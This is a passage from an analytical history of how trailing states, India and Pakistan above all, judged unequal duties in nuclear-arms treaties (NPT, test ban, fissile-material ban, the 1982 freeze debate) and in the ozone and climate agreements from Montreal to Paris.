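The complaint about unenforceable promises drew on the test ban. The ban's preamble had promised continued negotiations to end all nuclear tests, but four years later, Trivedi said, the world was further from that goal. He admitted that the nuclear powers would not accept a timetable for disarmament and asked for an article affirming their resolve to disarm. Article VI roughly met that request, but India was still dissatisfied. His successor, M. A. Husain, repeats Trivedi's description of the article as "an imperfect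 obligation with no sanction behind it" in the Eighteen-Nation Committee on Disarmament's *Final Verbatim Record of the Three Hundred and Seventy-Ninth Meeting* (1968). The credibility problem was that states that had given up the bomb would have little leverage left.

Trivedi also feared that the treaty would hold back development. He accused the nuclear powers of seeking a commercial monopoly on peaceful explosions and said that India did not believe in "throwing the baby away with the bath-water". This was his weakest argument, because a device that can dig a harbour can also destroy a city. A state free to develop one is effectively free to develop a bomb. India called its own 1974 test a peaceful explosion.

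India's proposed remedy shows that it objected to letting the gap between the nuclear powers and everyone else widen. Trivedi proposed that every state undertake to make no more nuclear weapons. The nuclear powers would have kept the weapons they had, and he acknowledged that the threat would stay frozen at its existing level. As Husain pointed out, such a treaty "would not involve the destruction of a single nuclear weapon". The entry ban froze only the list of nuclear powers, and Trivedi wanted to freeze the gap as well.

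### The case for unequal duties

The treaty's defenders could argue that a non-nuclear state gained more from its neighbours' restraint than it lost through its own, even if the treaty's duties were unequal. Kennedy had feared in 1963 that 15 to 25 countries might have nuclear weapons in the 1970s, and most neighbours of a new nuclear power would have been non-nuclear.

Suppose two neighbours without the bomb each rate being the only one to have it at 4, neither having it at 3, both having it at 2, and only the other having it at 1. Whatever the other does, each does better by building the bomb, because it gets 4 instead of 3 if the other doesn't build and 2 instead of 1 if the other does. So both build and end up with 2, whereas an inspected ban would give them 3 each.

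A distant nuclear power may gain even more from the ban, because it keeps its weapons and faces fewer armed states. If it gains 2 while each neighbour gains 1, the deal is worth 1 − *k*(2 − 1) to each neighbour in Grieco's formula. They should accept it as long as *k*, their sensitivity to relative gains, is below 1.

In August 1963, according to the NZPA-Reuter report *China's Economy Not Ready For Atom Bombs*, the Soviet Union accused China's leaders of not caring how far nuclear weapons spread among capitalist states, as long as China got a bomb of its own. It added that two or three bombs would exhaust China's economy without making the country secure.

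The example works only if the treaty restrains the neighbour a state fears. India's most dangerous neighbour was China, which had the bomb, would keep it under Article IX and had refused to sign anything. *NPT@50*, from the Indian defence institute IDSA, links India's demands in Geneva to China's first test, which had also prompted calls in India for an Indian bomb. The three nuclear powers in Geneva offered a Security Council resolution on aid to non-nuclear states under nuclear threat. Trivedi had already said of such offers that "security assurances or guarantees are not the same thing as security."

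The two sides disagreed partly about facts, including how much safety the treaty would bring to a country in India's position and what made nuclear weapons spread. Trivedi held that the existing nuclear powers caused new ones to emerge, and that the spread would continue unless the existing powers stopped production. He recalled that British and French delegates had said the same in the 1950s, before France and China tested. Later events count against him, since the Soviet arsenal roughly quadrupled between 1968 and the mid-1980s but the number of nuclear-armed states never came near Kennedy's figure. It is harder to say how much of that restraint the treaty produced, because many of the states that did not build a bomb also had American or Soviet protection.

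The dispute about fairness was partly about what to compare the treaty with. Compared with no treaty, it probably left most non-nuclear states better off. Trivedi compared it with the treaty described in resolution 2028, in which the nuclear powers would accept limits too. The American delegation answered India that if everyone insisted on full satisfaction before taking a step, "there would be no point in negotiation". Husain replied that India had never asked for all or nothing.

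The philosopher John Rawls proposed a stricter standard in *A Theory of Justice* (1971), although he meant it for the institutions of a single society. An inequality is just only if it works to the greatest benefit of those who are worst off. By that standard, the treaty would be fair only if no more equal treaty was possible. A production halt was out of reach mainly because the nuclear powers did not want it, though it also needed inspectors in Soviet plants, which Moscow had refused since the Baruch Plan. The nuclear powers' refusal gave weaker states a good reason to accept the terms available, but it did not make those terms fair, because the nuclear powers could hardly justify an unequal treaty by the lack of an equal one they had themselves ruled out.

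Trivedi made a similar point when other delegates told him to accept what was feasible. He answered that if it was unrealistic to expect the nuclear powers to limit themselves, it was equally unrealistic to expect non-aligned countries to welcome a discriminatory treaty.

### The vote of June 1968

Most states supported the treaty despite the charge of discrimination. On 12 June 1968 the General Assembly endorsed it by 95 votes to 4, with 21 abstentions, according to the *Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons* (1969). The IAEA lists Albania, Cuba, Tanzania and Zambia as the four against. India, Brazil, Argentina, Spain and France were among the abstainers. The People's Republic of China had no vote because the government in Taiwan still held China's seat.

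The abstentions partly support Lieshout's expectation that fear of relative loss is strongest among states close to the leaders. India, Brazil and Argentina, which abstained, had nuclear programmes and some prospect of building a bomb, and they stayed out of the treaty when it took effect in March 1970. But Sweden, which was at least as capable, voted in favour, and Niger, Rwanda and Malawi, which had no such prospect, also abstained. A vote in favour did not commit a state to join the treaty. South Africa voted for the resolution but stayed out for more than two decades and built several bombs.

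France announced that it would not sign but would behave as if it had. It gave up little by doing so, since the treaty would have allowed it to keep its arsenal. France and China remained outside the treaty until 1992, when they joined as nuclear-weapon states.

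## Later nuclear limits and who objected to them, 1974 to 2026

India exploded its first nuclear device on 18 May 1974, under the Rajasthan desert. The plutonium came from a research reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful use. India had never joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty, so the treaty's ban on new nuclear powers did not bind it.

In 1975, seven exporters of nuclear technology, including the United States, the Soviet Union and Canada, began meeting in London to agree on common rules of sale. They became the Nuclear Suppliers Group. In 1992 its members agreed not to sell reactors or fuel to any state outside the five recognised nuclear powers unless it opened all its nuclear plants to inspectors. India refused because some of its plants served its weapons programme. This denial of technology mainly affected India's electricity supply. By 2008 India was so short of uranium that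 its power reactors were running at about half capacity.

### India and the test ban

India had called for an end to nuclear testing since 1954, and in 1993 India and the United States co-sponsored a UN resolution for a test ban. But in August 1996 India blocked the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty at the Conference on Disarmament, a negotiating body in Geneva that decides by consensus.

In 1995 the members of the Non-Proliferation Treaty made it permanent. That October Pranab Mukherjee, India's foreign minister, told the UN that the treaty should have rested on a balance in which states without nuclear weapons would not seek them and states with them would not refine them or build more. "This balance was never honoured", he said. *Negotiating the CTBT*, an article by Arundhati Ghose, India's ambassador in Geneva, opens with this passage. From January 1996 Ghose asked for the test ban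 treaty to include a commitment to eliminate all nuclear weapons within a set time.

She also objected that the draft banned only explosions. According to Outlook India's *The scope of CTBT*, India wanted to delete the word "explosion" so that the ban would also cover computer simulation and laboratory tests. The five nuclear powers could base their simulations on more than 2,000 explosions, while India had only one to draw on. Zhou Enlai had complained of the same kind of advantage in 1963. By 1996 China had tested more than 40 times. It held its last test on 29 July that year, supported the new ban, and insisted that the ban not take effect until India joined.

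Enforcing India's proposed ban on laboratory tests would require inspectors to watch the inside of every weapons laboratory around the clock, which no nuclear power would allow.

On 20 June 1996 India announced that it would not sign the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty. Six days later it withdrew the monitoring stations it had agreed to host. Under the draft at that time, this withdrawal would have let the treaty take effect without India. On 28 June the chairman of the negotiations produced a new draft, under which the treaty could take effect only after 44 named states, including India, had ratified it. Britain, Russia, China and Pakistan had pressed for a clause of this kind. In *Statement re*, India's new foreign minister, Gujral (1996), told parliament that the nuclear powers wanted "to retain their nuclear hegemony".

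RFE/RL (1996) reported that the American negotiator, Stephen Ledogar, called India "insincere" and said it opposed the ban only to keep open its option of building weapons. He had good grounds for saying so. In December 1995 American satellites had detected preparations for an Indian test, which India dropped under American pressure, and India knew that the nuclear powers would refuse a timetable for disarmament. But wanting a bomb does not make India's objection to a freeze false, because a halt does most harm to a state that is trying to catch up. India's offer to let the others adopt the ban, as long as they did not bind India, also counts in its favour.

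The UN General Assembly adopted the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty on 10 September 1996 by 158 votes to 3. It has still not entered into force, partly because of India, but also because the US Senate rejected it in 1999 and China has signed but not ratified it.

### "Nuclear apartheid"

India tested five nuclear devices on 11 and 13 May 1998, and Pakistan followed with tests on 28 and 30 May. That autumn Singh (1998), an adviser to the Indian prime minister, defended India's tests in *Against Nuclear Apartheid*, published in the American journal *Foreign Affairs*.

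Jaswant Singh argued that nuclear weapons already protected most of the world. Four nuclear powers guarded a zone from Vancouver to Vladivostok, the United States also covered Latin America, Japan, South Korea and Australasia, and China had its own arsenal. Only Africa and southern Asia were left out. He took Western governments' insistence on keeping their weapons as proof that they believed in nuclear deterrence, and he saw no reason why it should work for them but not for India. He concluded that either everyone should disarm or every state had an equal claim to security. He thought India could have gone without openly building weapons while the five arsenals were officially temporary, but that the 1995 extension of the Non-Proliferation Treaty had made them legitimate forever.

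Pakistan and Iran could use the principle of equal security to justify their own bombs, yet Singh listed the spread of nuclear technology to Pakistan and the Gulf among the threats to India. His dates also weaken his argument. He traced India's nuclear capability to 1974 and wrote that the subcontinent had been secretly nuclear for at least 11 years. The extension may explain why India tested openly in 1998, but not why it already had bombs to test. An article in the South Asian magazine Himal also rejected the security case, arguing that India's relations with China had improved and that India was safer than it had been ten years earlier.

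After the tests, India announced that it would carry out no more, and Singh wrote that it now met the basic obligation of the test ban, an obligation it had rejected two years earlier. India now had data from five more explosions and so, like France and China before it, had less to lose from a halt. Some people in India doubted that it had caught up. In 2009 K. Santhanam, a scientist who had helped run the tests, said that the hydrogen bomb had fallen far short of its intended power and that India should not sign the ban.

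On 6 September 2008 the Nuclear Suppliers Group exempted India from its 1992 rule. In return India confirmed that it would stop testing and would open 14 of its 22 power reactors to inspectors by 2014. It did not have to join the Non-Proliferation Treaty or stop making material for bombs. India thus gained much of the peaceful nuclear trade promised under the treaty to states without nuclear weapons, while keeping its arsenal. After objecting for forty years to a treaty with two classes of state, India accepted a status between the two. The United States refused to offer Pakistan the same status.

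### The United States as the trailing state

In 1980 Randall Forsberg, an American defence researcher, proposed a nuclear freeze, under which the United States and the Soviet Union would stop testing, producing and deploying nuclear weapons and the missiles and aircraft that carry them. By April 1982 a poll had found that 74 per cent of Americans supported a freeze that both sides could verify.

President Reagan opposed a nuclear freeze on the grounds that the United States was behind. At a news conference on 31 March 1982, he said that the Soviet Union had "a definite margin of superiority" (Reagan Library, 1982). Time's *Congress and the White House agonize over arms control* described this as going well beyond what his recent predecessors had said. In a radio address on 17 April 1982, he said a freeze would be fine between equals, but "We cannot accept an agreement which perpetuates current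 disparities" (Reagan Library, 1982).

Reagan gave his figures in a televised speech on 22 November 1982 (text also from the Reagan Library). *The Nuclear Freeze*, from the National Academies, sets out the different measures the freeze campaign used.

| Measure in 1982 | Who was ahead |
|---|---|
| Land-based intercontinental missiles | Soviet Union, by a third (Reagan) |
| New missile submarines in 15 years | Soviet Union, with 60; the United States commissioned none until 1981 (Reagan) |
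| Land-based intermediate-range missiles | Soviet Union, by 600 to none (Reagan) |
| Total strategic warheads | United States (freeze campaign) |
| Intercontinental bombers | United States, by number and payload (freeze campaign) |
| Long-range cruise missiles | United States (freeze campaign) |

Both lists were broadly accurate. Supporters of the freeze added that each side could destroy the other's cities many times over, so a lead in any one category hardly mattered. The Texas Observer (1982) pointed out that the Pentagon's own annual report had called the two sides "roughly equal in strategic nuclear power". Forsberg argued that the balance was stable because neither side could disarm the other by striking first. Her case was stronger on the strategic balance as a whole, but Reagan's was stronger on Europe, where the Soviet Union had hundreds of intermediate-range missiles and the United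 States had none comparable.

Critics also objected that the freeze would stop new bombers but not new air defences. Soviet defences would improve while American bombers stayed the same, so the gap would widen even if both sides complied fully. Critics added that the United States would be freezing an older force than the Soviet Union's, since many B-52 bombers were older than their pilots. Forsberg's side replied that crews could keep old aircraft flying almost indefinitely by replacing parts. The House of Representatives addressed the first objection by adding air defences to its version of the freeze.

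Reagan also argued that if both sides froze, the Soviet Union would have no reason to give anything up. He said that Moscow had refused to discuss its missiles in Europe until America's allies asked for some of their own. In a speech on 8 March 1983, which the US State Department reprints, he said a freeze "would reward the Soviet Union" for its build-up.

He also said he would agree to a freeze if only he could freeze "the Soviets' global desires". No change in the terms could have met that condition, which suggests that the numbers were not his whole objection. His own proposal for strategic weapons called for equal numbers of ballistic missiles and their warheads, the weapons in which the Soviet Union was strongest, and left bombers and cruise missiles for later. On intermediate-range missiles, however, he offered equal terms, under which neither side would have any.

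The House rejected a freeze by 204 votes to 202 in August 1982. In May 1983 it passed a heavily amended version by 278 to 149. Under that version the freeze would lapse if reductions did not follow within a set time, which would have given the trailing state a way out, much as Japan had under the Washington treaty. The Senate voted the freeze down that October.

The United States began deploying its own missiles in Europe in November 1983. Four years later, it and the Soviet Union agreed to destroy all their land-based missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 kilometres. The Soviet Union gave up 1,846 missiles and the United States 846. The United States, the trailing state, had refused a halt, built up its missiles and then obtained a ceiling of zero. This outcome fit Reagan's argument about leverage, although the treaty also depended on the Soviet leader, Mikhail Gorbachev, wanting to cut military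 spending.

The two countries had held the opposite positions in 1964. According to the National Academies, the United States proposed a freeze on strategic missiles and bombers while it was far ahead, and the Soviet Union refused because the freeze would have kept it behind. The Soviet Union was right that it would catch up without a limit. By Reagan's own account, the two forces were nearly equal by 1972.

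### Pakistan and the ban on new bomb material

Every nuclear weapon contains plutonium or highly enriched uranium, known as fissile materials. A treaty against making more of them for weapons would limit how many bombs a state could build, but each state would keep the material it had already made.

American presidents promoted such a ban in the 1950s and 1960s, when the United States had by far the larger stock. The National Security Archive's *We can't go on the way we are* describes how Moscow rejected the ban until it had caught up. Pakistan now objects for a similar reason, fearing that it lags behind India. In 1995 the Conference on Disarmament agreed to negotiate a ban and left open whether it would cover existing stocks. Pakistan has blocked the talks since 2009. It also complains about the 2008 waiver, which lets India run its inspected reactors on imported uranium and save its own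 for bombs.

Mid-2020s estimates of the two stocks, including those of the International Panel on Fissile Materials, a group of independent experts, have wide margins of error. Rounded figures follow.

| | India | Pakistan |
|---|---|---|
| Weapon-grade plutonium | 700 kg | 550 kg |
| Highly enriched uranium | 5 tonnes, mostly for submarine fuel | 5 tonnes, mostly for weapons |
| Reactor-grade plutonium outside inspection | about 8 tonnes | little or none |
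| Warheads, January 2025 | 180 | 170 |

If a bomb takes 5 kg of weapon-grade plutonium, India has enough for 140 bombs and Pakistan for 110. Pakistan's four production reactors can make perhaps 40 kg a year and India's one about 20 kg, so if they kept running, Pakistan would close the 150 kg gap in seven and a half years. A ban on new production would preserve the gap, so the freeze objection holds on these figures.

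Counting uranium as well reverses the result. At 20 kg a bomb, Pakistan's 5 tonnes would make another 250 bombs, for a total of 360. Most of India's enriched uranium is not pure enough for a practical weapon. By this count Pakistan leads by 360 to 140, and a ban would protect its lead.

Pakistan is behind India only if India's reactor-grade plutonium is counted. India separated this plutonium from the spent fuel of power stations and says it is for breeder reactors, which produce more plutonium than they consume. Reactor-grade plutonium is harder to handle than weapon-grade, but the United States exploded a device made from it in 1962. At 8 kg a bomb, India's 8 tonnes would make 1,000 bombs, raising its total from 140 to 1,140, compared with Pakistan's 360.

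Without a ban, the breeder could also widen the gap. The physicists Alexander Glaser and M. V. Ramana estimated in 2007 that India's first large breeder, which India keeps closed to inspectors, could produce about 140 kg of weapon-grade plutonium a year. If India used it that way, India would produce 160 kg a year in total to Pakistan's 40, and the gap would grow by 120 kg a year. An inspected ban on production would then help Pakistan even if it left all existing stocks alone, so the more seriously Pakistan takes the threat from the breeder, the weaker its case against the ban.

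Pakistan wants a treaty that also covers existing stocks. One version would put all reactor-grade plutonium under inspection and forbid its use in weapons. India would give up little if the material really is for electricity, and offering these terms would test whether Pakistan's objection is sincere, but India has not done so. Singh wrote in 1998 that India would join talks on a treaty to stop future production, the kind of halt Trivedi had proposed in 1967.

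The United States, Russia, Britain and France have all announced that they no longer make fissile material for weapons. They can easily do without new production, since both the United States and Russia have hundreds of tonnes left over from the Cold War.

### The promise to disarm

When the Non-Proliferation Treaty came up for extension in 1995, Indonesia and a group of other states proposed renewing it for 25 years at a time. The nuclear powers wanted it to be permanent, and on 11 May they secured this without a vote. In exchange, they accepted political commitments that included a test ban by 1996, an early treaty on fissile material, and "systematic and progressive efforts" to reduce nuclear weapons.

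China tested a bomb four days later, and France carried out six tests between that September and the following January. The Japanese government called the tests a betrayal of the states that had just agreed to the extension. China and France then stopped testing and signed the test ban. The talks on fissile material never properly began. In 1996 the International Court of Justice advised that states had a duty both to pursue and to complete negotiations on nuclear disarmament, but none followed.

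There was more progress on the third commitment, as the United States and Russia went on to scrap most of their Cold War arsenals. They did so mainly because of agreements with each other and their own judgement of what they needed, so the 1995 bargain probably had little to do with it.

States without nuclear weapons then sought a treaty with equal duties for all members. On 7 July 2017, 122 countries adopted the Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons, which bans every member from having them and so fully removes the grounds for a charge of discrimination. Perera (2026), in *TPNW First Review Conference 2026*, counts 101 states that support the treaty and reports nine decisions by consensus at its first review conference. But no nuclear-armed state took part in the negotiations or has joined since, so for now the treaty binds only states that have no nuclear weapons to give up.

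The eleventh review conference of the Non-Proliferation Treaty ended in New York on 22 May 2026 without an agreed document, the third in a row to fail (United Nations, *Review Conference Ends without Consensus Outcome amid Rising Nuclear Risks*). The final dispute was over Iran. Diplomats told Arms Control Today (*2026 NPT Review Conference Stymied by Disputes*, 2026) that the United States insisted on language faulting Iran's nuclear programme. Iran rejected this language and objected that the text no longer condemned American and Israeli attacks on its nuclear plants.

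Observers disagree about how much disarmament had to do with the failure. Goodman (2026), in *The 11th NPT Review Conference ends with a whimper*, blames a single regional issue, as in 2015 and 2022. Chatham House's *Global cooperation on nuclear disarmament looks even further away* (2026) also blames the five nuclear powers for refusing to discuss disarmament seriously. Goodman seems right about what finally blocked agreement, but the document would have changed little if it had passed. The Arms Control Association's *States Reaffirm Importance of Nonproliferation Treaty, But U.S.-Iran Dispute Blocks Consensus Outcome* (2026) describes a modest text that repeated the commitments of 1995, 2000 and 2010. Kimball (2026), in *Cracks in the Foundation of the NPT*, found strong verbal support for the treaty but weak action. Khotcholava (2026), in *The fault lines that persist six months on*, wrote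 that the divisions over disarmament remained six months later.

New START, the last treaty that limited American and Russian strategic weapons, had expired that February.

### What happened to the gap

The world had about 39,000 nuclear warheads when the Non-Proliferation Treaty opened for signature in 1968. The total peaked at about 70,000 in 1986 and fell to roughly 39,000 by 1995, when the treaty became permanent. The Stockholm International Peace Research Institute counted 12,241 in January 2025. The cuts have slowed since the 1990s, and China is building up quickly, from perhaps 350 warheads in 2021 to 600 in 2025.

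The gap in warheads between a state with no bomb and the United States or Russia has therefore shrunk by tens of thousands since the 1980s. That hardly changes the state's position, since a few hundred warheads are enough to destroy most countries. Measured in years since the first American bomb, the gap has grown from 23 in 1968 to 81 in 2026.

Nine states now have nuclear weapons, far fewer than Kennedy had feared. India, South Africa, Pakistan and North Korea built bombs after 1968, and Israel is thought to have built its first just before then. South Africa had dismantled its six bombs by 1991. Belarus, Kazakhstan and Ukraine inherited Soviet weapons and had handed them all to Russia by the end of 1996.

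Among the states that stayed out of the treaty, France and China did best. They kept building weapons and faced almost no penalty for joining late. India also built a bomb, but it went without foreign reactors and fuel for decades. South Korea joined in 1975, imported reactors, learned to build its own and now exports them. It gets about 30 per cent of its electricity from nuclear power, compared with about 3 per cent for India.

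It is also unclear whether the bomb made India safer. India has far more people and a much larger army than Pakistan, but that advantage counted for less once both had the bomb. The two countries fought in the mountains of Kashmir in 1999 and exchanged missile and air strikes in May 2025. The case that Pakistan gained is stronger, since it was the weaker of the two.

The strongest evidence for staying out of the Non-Proliferation Treaty is what happened to some states that joined. Ukraine gave up the warheads on its soil in exchange for assurances that Russia, the United States and Britain would respect its borders, and Russia invaded it in 2014 and again in 2022. Ukraine never had the codes to fire those weapons, so it is uncertain what keeping them would have achieved. Iran was a member when the United States and Israel bombed its nuclear plants, though the International Atomic Energy Agency's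 board had found it in breach of its inspection duties. No one has attacked North Korea in this way since it left the treaty in 2003 and built a bomb, but it was poor and isolated before it left and remains so.

Sweden, Japan and West Germany, which could all have built nuclear weapons, joined the treaty and prospered without them. Refusal mainly benefited states that already had a programme close to producing a bomb and could withstand the consequences of continuing alone. Most members had no such programme, and by staying out they would have lost access to nuclear trade without coming any closer to a weapon.

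## Developing countries' terms in the ozone and climate treaties, 1987 to 2015

The Non-Proliferation Treaty promised its members help with nuclear energy, but a member that received none still had to forgo nuclear weapons. In 1990 developing countries secured a treaty that made their restraint depend on receiving help. It covered chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), used in refrigerators, aerosol cans and foam, and halons, used in fire extinguishers. Both destroy the ozone that shields life from ultraviolet radiation.

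The Montreal Protocol of September 1987 required industrialised countries to cut their use of the main CFCs to half the 1986 level by 1999. Developing countries got differentiated obligations, meaning duties that are lighter or later for poorer or trailing states. Under the original text of *Article 5* (Ozone Secretariat), a developing country that used less than 0.3 kg of the chemicals per person each year could wait ten years before cutting, and could increase its use up to that level in the meantime.

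China and India used about a tenth or less of the 0.3 kg a head they were allowed, so they had plenty of room to grow. But the terms also preserved a gap. Americans used more than 1.2 kg a head in 1986, and would have about 0.6 kg after halving that. A developing country that grew to its full allowance would later have to halve its use too, leaving it at a quarter of the American level.

### Why China and India stayed out

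In January 1988 the U.S. State Department asked its embassies in Beijing and New Delhi how to persuade the two governments to join the Montreal Protocol. Its cable, *Montreal Protocol on Ozone-Depleting Chemicals* (U.S. Department of State, 1988), noted that China and India used little of the chemicals so far but could come to use a great deal. At 0.3 kg a head, China alone would have used about as much as the United States did in 1986. The cable suggested that diplomats mention the ten-year delay and the ban that members would place on imports of the chemicals, and of products containing them, from countries outside the treaty.

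Neither the delay nor the trade ban was enough. *The Experience of the Montreal Protocol* (DeSombre 2000) explains that the delay came with only a vague promise of aid, and that the trade ban mainly threatened countries that had to import CFCs. China and India could make their own and might have supplied a rival bloc of non-members.

Chinese ministries disagreed about joining the Montreal Protocol, according to Zhao and Ortolano's *The Chinese Government's Role in Implementing Multilateral Environmental Agreements*, which draws on interviews with officials. The Ministry of Chemical Industry feared that imported substitutes would force CFC plants to close, most of which had only just opened. The State Planning Commission thought that China lacked the money and technology to switch. The Ministry of Light Industry wanted to join because the refrigerator makers it supervised would otherwise lose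 export markets. The ministries agreed that China should stay out until the treaty guaranteed aid. They seem to have worried less about China's share of CFCs than about depending on foreigners for substitutes.

China and India then lobbied together for an international fund, arguing that rich countries had done most of the damage and should bear most of the cost. The United States at first opposed a fund because it feared the precedent. But at a conference in London in June 1990, the parties created the Multilateral Fund to cover the extra cost of switching to other chemicals. Its budget for the first three years was $160 million, with another $80 million if China and India joined. The parties also agreed to end CFCs altogether, by 2000 in industrialised countries and ten years later in developing ones. That made the limit zero for everyone, which removed the gap left by the 1987 terms.

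The Ozone Secretariat's amended text of Article 5 states that developing countries' compliance will "depend upon the effective implementation" of the promises on finance and technology. A country that cannot comply because the help was inadequate may notify the secretariat, and the other countries cannot begin non-compliance proceedings against it until they have met to consider its case. Rich and developing countries have equal seats on the committee that runs the fund, and any vote needs a majority in each group. These terms reduce the credibility problem because a trailing state keeps some leverage after it joins.

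Maneka Gandhi, India's minister of state for the environment, told parliament that August that the conference had "largely accepted" India's position on money and technology (Rajya Sabha, *Written Answers to Questions*, 1990). China joined on 14 June 1991 and India on 19 June 1992, according to the Ozone Secretariat's *Status of ratification, accession, acceptance or approval of the agreements* (2008). Both had stated their conditions in advance and joined once the others met them, which is good evidence that they meant what they said. Mexico and Brazil joined before the fund existed, so not every developing country needed money to join.

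### What happened to consumption

Industrialised countries stopped using new halons in 1994 and CFCs in 1996, apart from a few exempted uses. Developing countries could still increase their use, and the bigger producers had good reason to do so. Higher use in 1995 to 1997 would raise the level at which their consumption froze in 1999, and the fund would probably pay to convert whatever plants they had built. In 1996 China applied for money to convert one halon plant while it was building others. The fund's committee then stopped paying for such projects, as DeSombre recounts.

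By 1997 China accounted for 30 per cent of the world's consumption of ozone-depleting substances and 34 per cent of production, partly because the countries that had previously made and used the most had stopped. China met the 1999 freeze on CFCs, and developing countries as a group ended CFCs and halons by 2010. Our World in Data's *Ozone layer* shows that global consumption of ozone-depleting substances fell by more than 60 per cent between 1986 and 1995, and by 99.7 per cent between 1986 and 2018. There was some cheating. In 2018 scientists reported that emissions of one CFC had been rising again, and they later traced much of the increase to eastern China, after which the emissions fell.

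The delay for developing countries has stayed at roughly a decade with each new generation of chemicals. HCFCs, an early replacement for CFCs, do less harm to ozone. HFCs do almost none but are powerful greenhouse gases, and the parties agreed to cut them in the Kigali Amendment of 2016.

| | Industrialised countries | Developing countries |
|---|---|---|
| CFCs frozen | 1989 | 1999 |
| CFCs ended | 1996 | 2010 |
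| HCFCs ended, except for some servicing | 2020 | 2030 |
| HFCs cut by 80 to 85 per cent | 2036 | 2045 or 2047 |

China and India had bargained together since the 1980s, but China, by then the world's largest HFC producer, accepted the earlier of the two HFC schedules for developing countries, while India held out for the later one.

Donors pledged $5.14 billion to the Multilateral Fund between 1991 and 2025, and the fund paid out $3.90 billion, according to its *Pioneering environmental change*. Donors did not always pay on time. In December 1994 the fund was nearly $10 million short for projects that qualified, and Zhao and Ortolano report that some experts thought donors had slowed their payments once developing countries had joined the treaty. Developing countries also used their leverage, as when Malaysia indicated in 1999 that it would delay its phase-out until more money arrived. In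 November 2026 the parties agreed on $695 million for the next three years, of which the Ozone Secretariat counts only $360 million as new money. The treaty's expert panel had estimated the need at $1.23 billion to $1.69 billion, according to allAfrica's *Rwanda* (2026).

Technology was harder to obtain than money, because private companies held the patents. The Indian trade economist Jayashree Watal found that suppliers quoted Indian firms high prices for substitute technologies, or demanded majority ownership or limits on exports. Down To Earth's *Monkeying with money* (1994) asked whether the Montreal Protocol would hold poor countries captive to multinational corporations. China was not held captive, since it now makes most of the world's air conditioners.

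### Equal shares of the atmosphere

In 1990 the World Resources Institute, an American research organisation, published a ranking of countries by net greenhouse-gas emissions, with Brazil, China and India in the top five. Anil Agarwal and Sunita Narain, of the Centre for Science and Environment in Delhi, attacked the ranking in *Global Warming in an Unequal World* (1991), subtitled "a case of environmental colonialism".

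Agarwal and Narain objected mainly to how the institute had treated natural sinks, the oceans and forests that absorb about half of the carbon dioxide people emit. The institute had credited each country with a share of the sinks in proportion to its emissions, so the biggest polluters got the most credit. Agarwal and Narain gave every person an equal share instead. If a rich country of 20 people emits 70 units, a poor country of 80 people emits 30, and the sinks absorb 50, the institute's method credits the rich country with 35 units and the poor country with 15. Equal shares per person credit them with 10 and 40.

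| | Rich country | Poor country |
|---|---|---|
| Emissions | 70 | 30 |
| Net emissions, sinks shared by emissions | 35 | 15 |
| Net emissions, sinks shared by population | 60 | −10 |

If the sinks are shared by population, the poor country has 10 units to spare, which Agarwal and Narain would have let it sell. They also thought it wrong to count methane from subsistence farmers' rice fields the same way as car exhaust.

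Equal percentage cuts would preserve the existing ratio between countries, as the naval ratios did. In 1990 the average American emitted about 20 tonnes of carbon dioxide and the average Indian about 0.7. Cutting both by a fifth would bring them to 16 and 0.56 tonnes, and the American would still emit nearly 29 times as much. Equal shares would instead set the same ceiling for each person, so the average Indian could emit more, while the average American would have to cut emissions or pay.

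One objection is that allowances based on population reward countries for having more people, though fixing the population figures at a past year would solve this. A harder objection to answer is that a national average hides the high emissions of a country's rich behind the low emissions of its poor. Agarwal and Narain's scheme would also have required enormous payments from rich countries, which no rich government would agree to.

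The UN climate convention of 1992 adopted a vaguer principle, "common but differentiated responsibilities", under which every state has a duty to protect the climate but rich states should lead. It also repeated the bargain made in London that how far developing countries carried out their duties would depend on finance and technology from rich ones. But it dropped the ozone treaty's numerical test, under which a country that went above 0.3 kg a head could lose its delay. Instead, the convention listed the countries with heavier duties, and South Korea, Singapore and the Gulf states stayed off the list as they grew rich.

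### Kyoto, the Senate and Paris

Governments were due to meet in Kyoto in December 1997 to agree on binding targets only for the listed countries. On 25 July, the US Senate resolved by 95 votes to 0 that the United States should not sign such an agreement unless it also set "new specific scheduled commitments" for developing countries in the same period. The resolution also opposed any agreement that would seriously harm the American economy. Like trailing states before them, senators were objecting to a relative loss, because they feared that factories and jobs would move to countries without limits.

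The Senate asked developing countries to "limit or reduce" emissions, not to match developed countries' cuts, so a promise to slow the growth of their emissions might have been enough. But it required their commitments in the same period as developed countries', which ruled out a ten-year delay like the one it had accepted without a dissenting vote when it approved the Montreal Protocol in 1988.

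The Kyoto Protocol set emissions targets for industralised countries that averaged about 5 per cent below 1990 levels for 2008 to 2012, and set none for developing countries. President Clinton's administration signed the protocol but never sent it to the Senate, and President Bush rejected it in 2001. Global carbon dioxide emissions were about 50 per cent higher in 2012 than in 1990. China's had roughly quadrupled, and had passed America's in about 2006. The senators were right that countries without targets would catch up, but it is much less clear that Kyoto helped them, because China was growing fast anyway and the United States, its main rival, never accepted the limit.

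Under the Paris Agreement of 2015, each state writes its own pledge. States must submit their pledges and report on them, but are not obliged to achieve them. This design largely answers the freeze objection, since no state has to accept a limit that others chose for it, but it also leaves the limits weak. UNFCCC's *Presidency-led Party-driven cover decision* (2026), a draft decision from the November 2026 climate conference, counted 167 parties with new pledges and estimated warming at about 2.6°C if parties carried out their current plans in full. Some projections from before the agreement had exceeded 4°C. Climate funding also arrived late. Rich countries promised in 2009 to raise $100 billion a year by 2020 but first did so in 2022.

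### Kicking away the ladder

In *Kicking Away the Ladder* (2002), Ha-Joon Chang, an economist then at Cambridge, made the broader accusation that rich countries were using trade rules, patent treaties and loan conditions to restrict methods they had once used themselves. He took the title from Friedrich List, a German economist who wrote in 1841 that Britain had climbed to greatness behind tariffs and then preached free trade to everyone else. Chang argued that nearly all of today's rich countries had protected young industries, and that many had also copied foreign inventions. The United States had some of the world's highest tariffs on manufactures for most of the period from 1816 to 1945, and the Netherlands had no patent law from 1869 to 1912.

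The trade historian Douglas Irwin replied that Chang had looked only at countries that succeeded. Many poor countries also had high tariffs and stayed poor, so the history does not show that tariffs caused the growth. The United States also had a huge internal market, plentiful land and steady immigration, and may have grown in spite of its tariffs. Chang's best counter-evidence was the slower growth after 1980, when many developing countries opened their markets. Income per head in developing countries grew about half as fast as in the previous two decades, but debt crises and falling commodity prices also struck after 1980.

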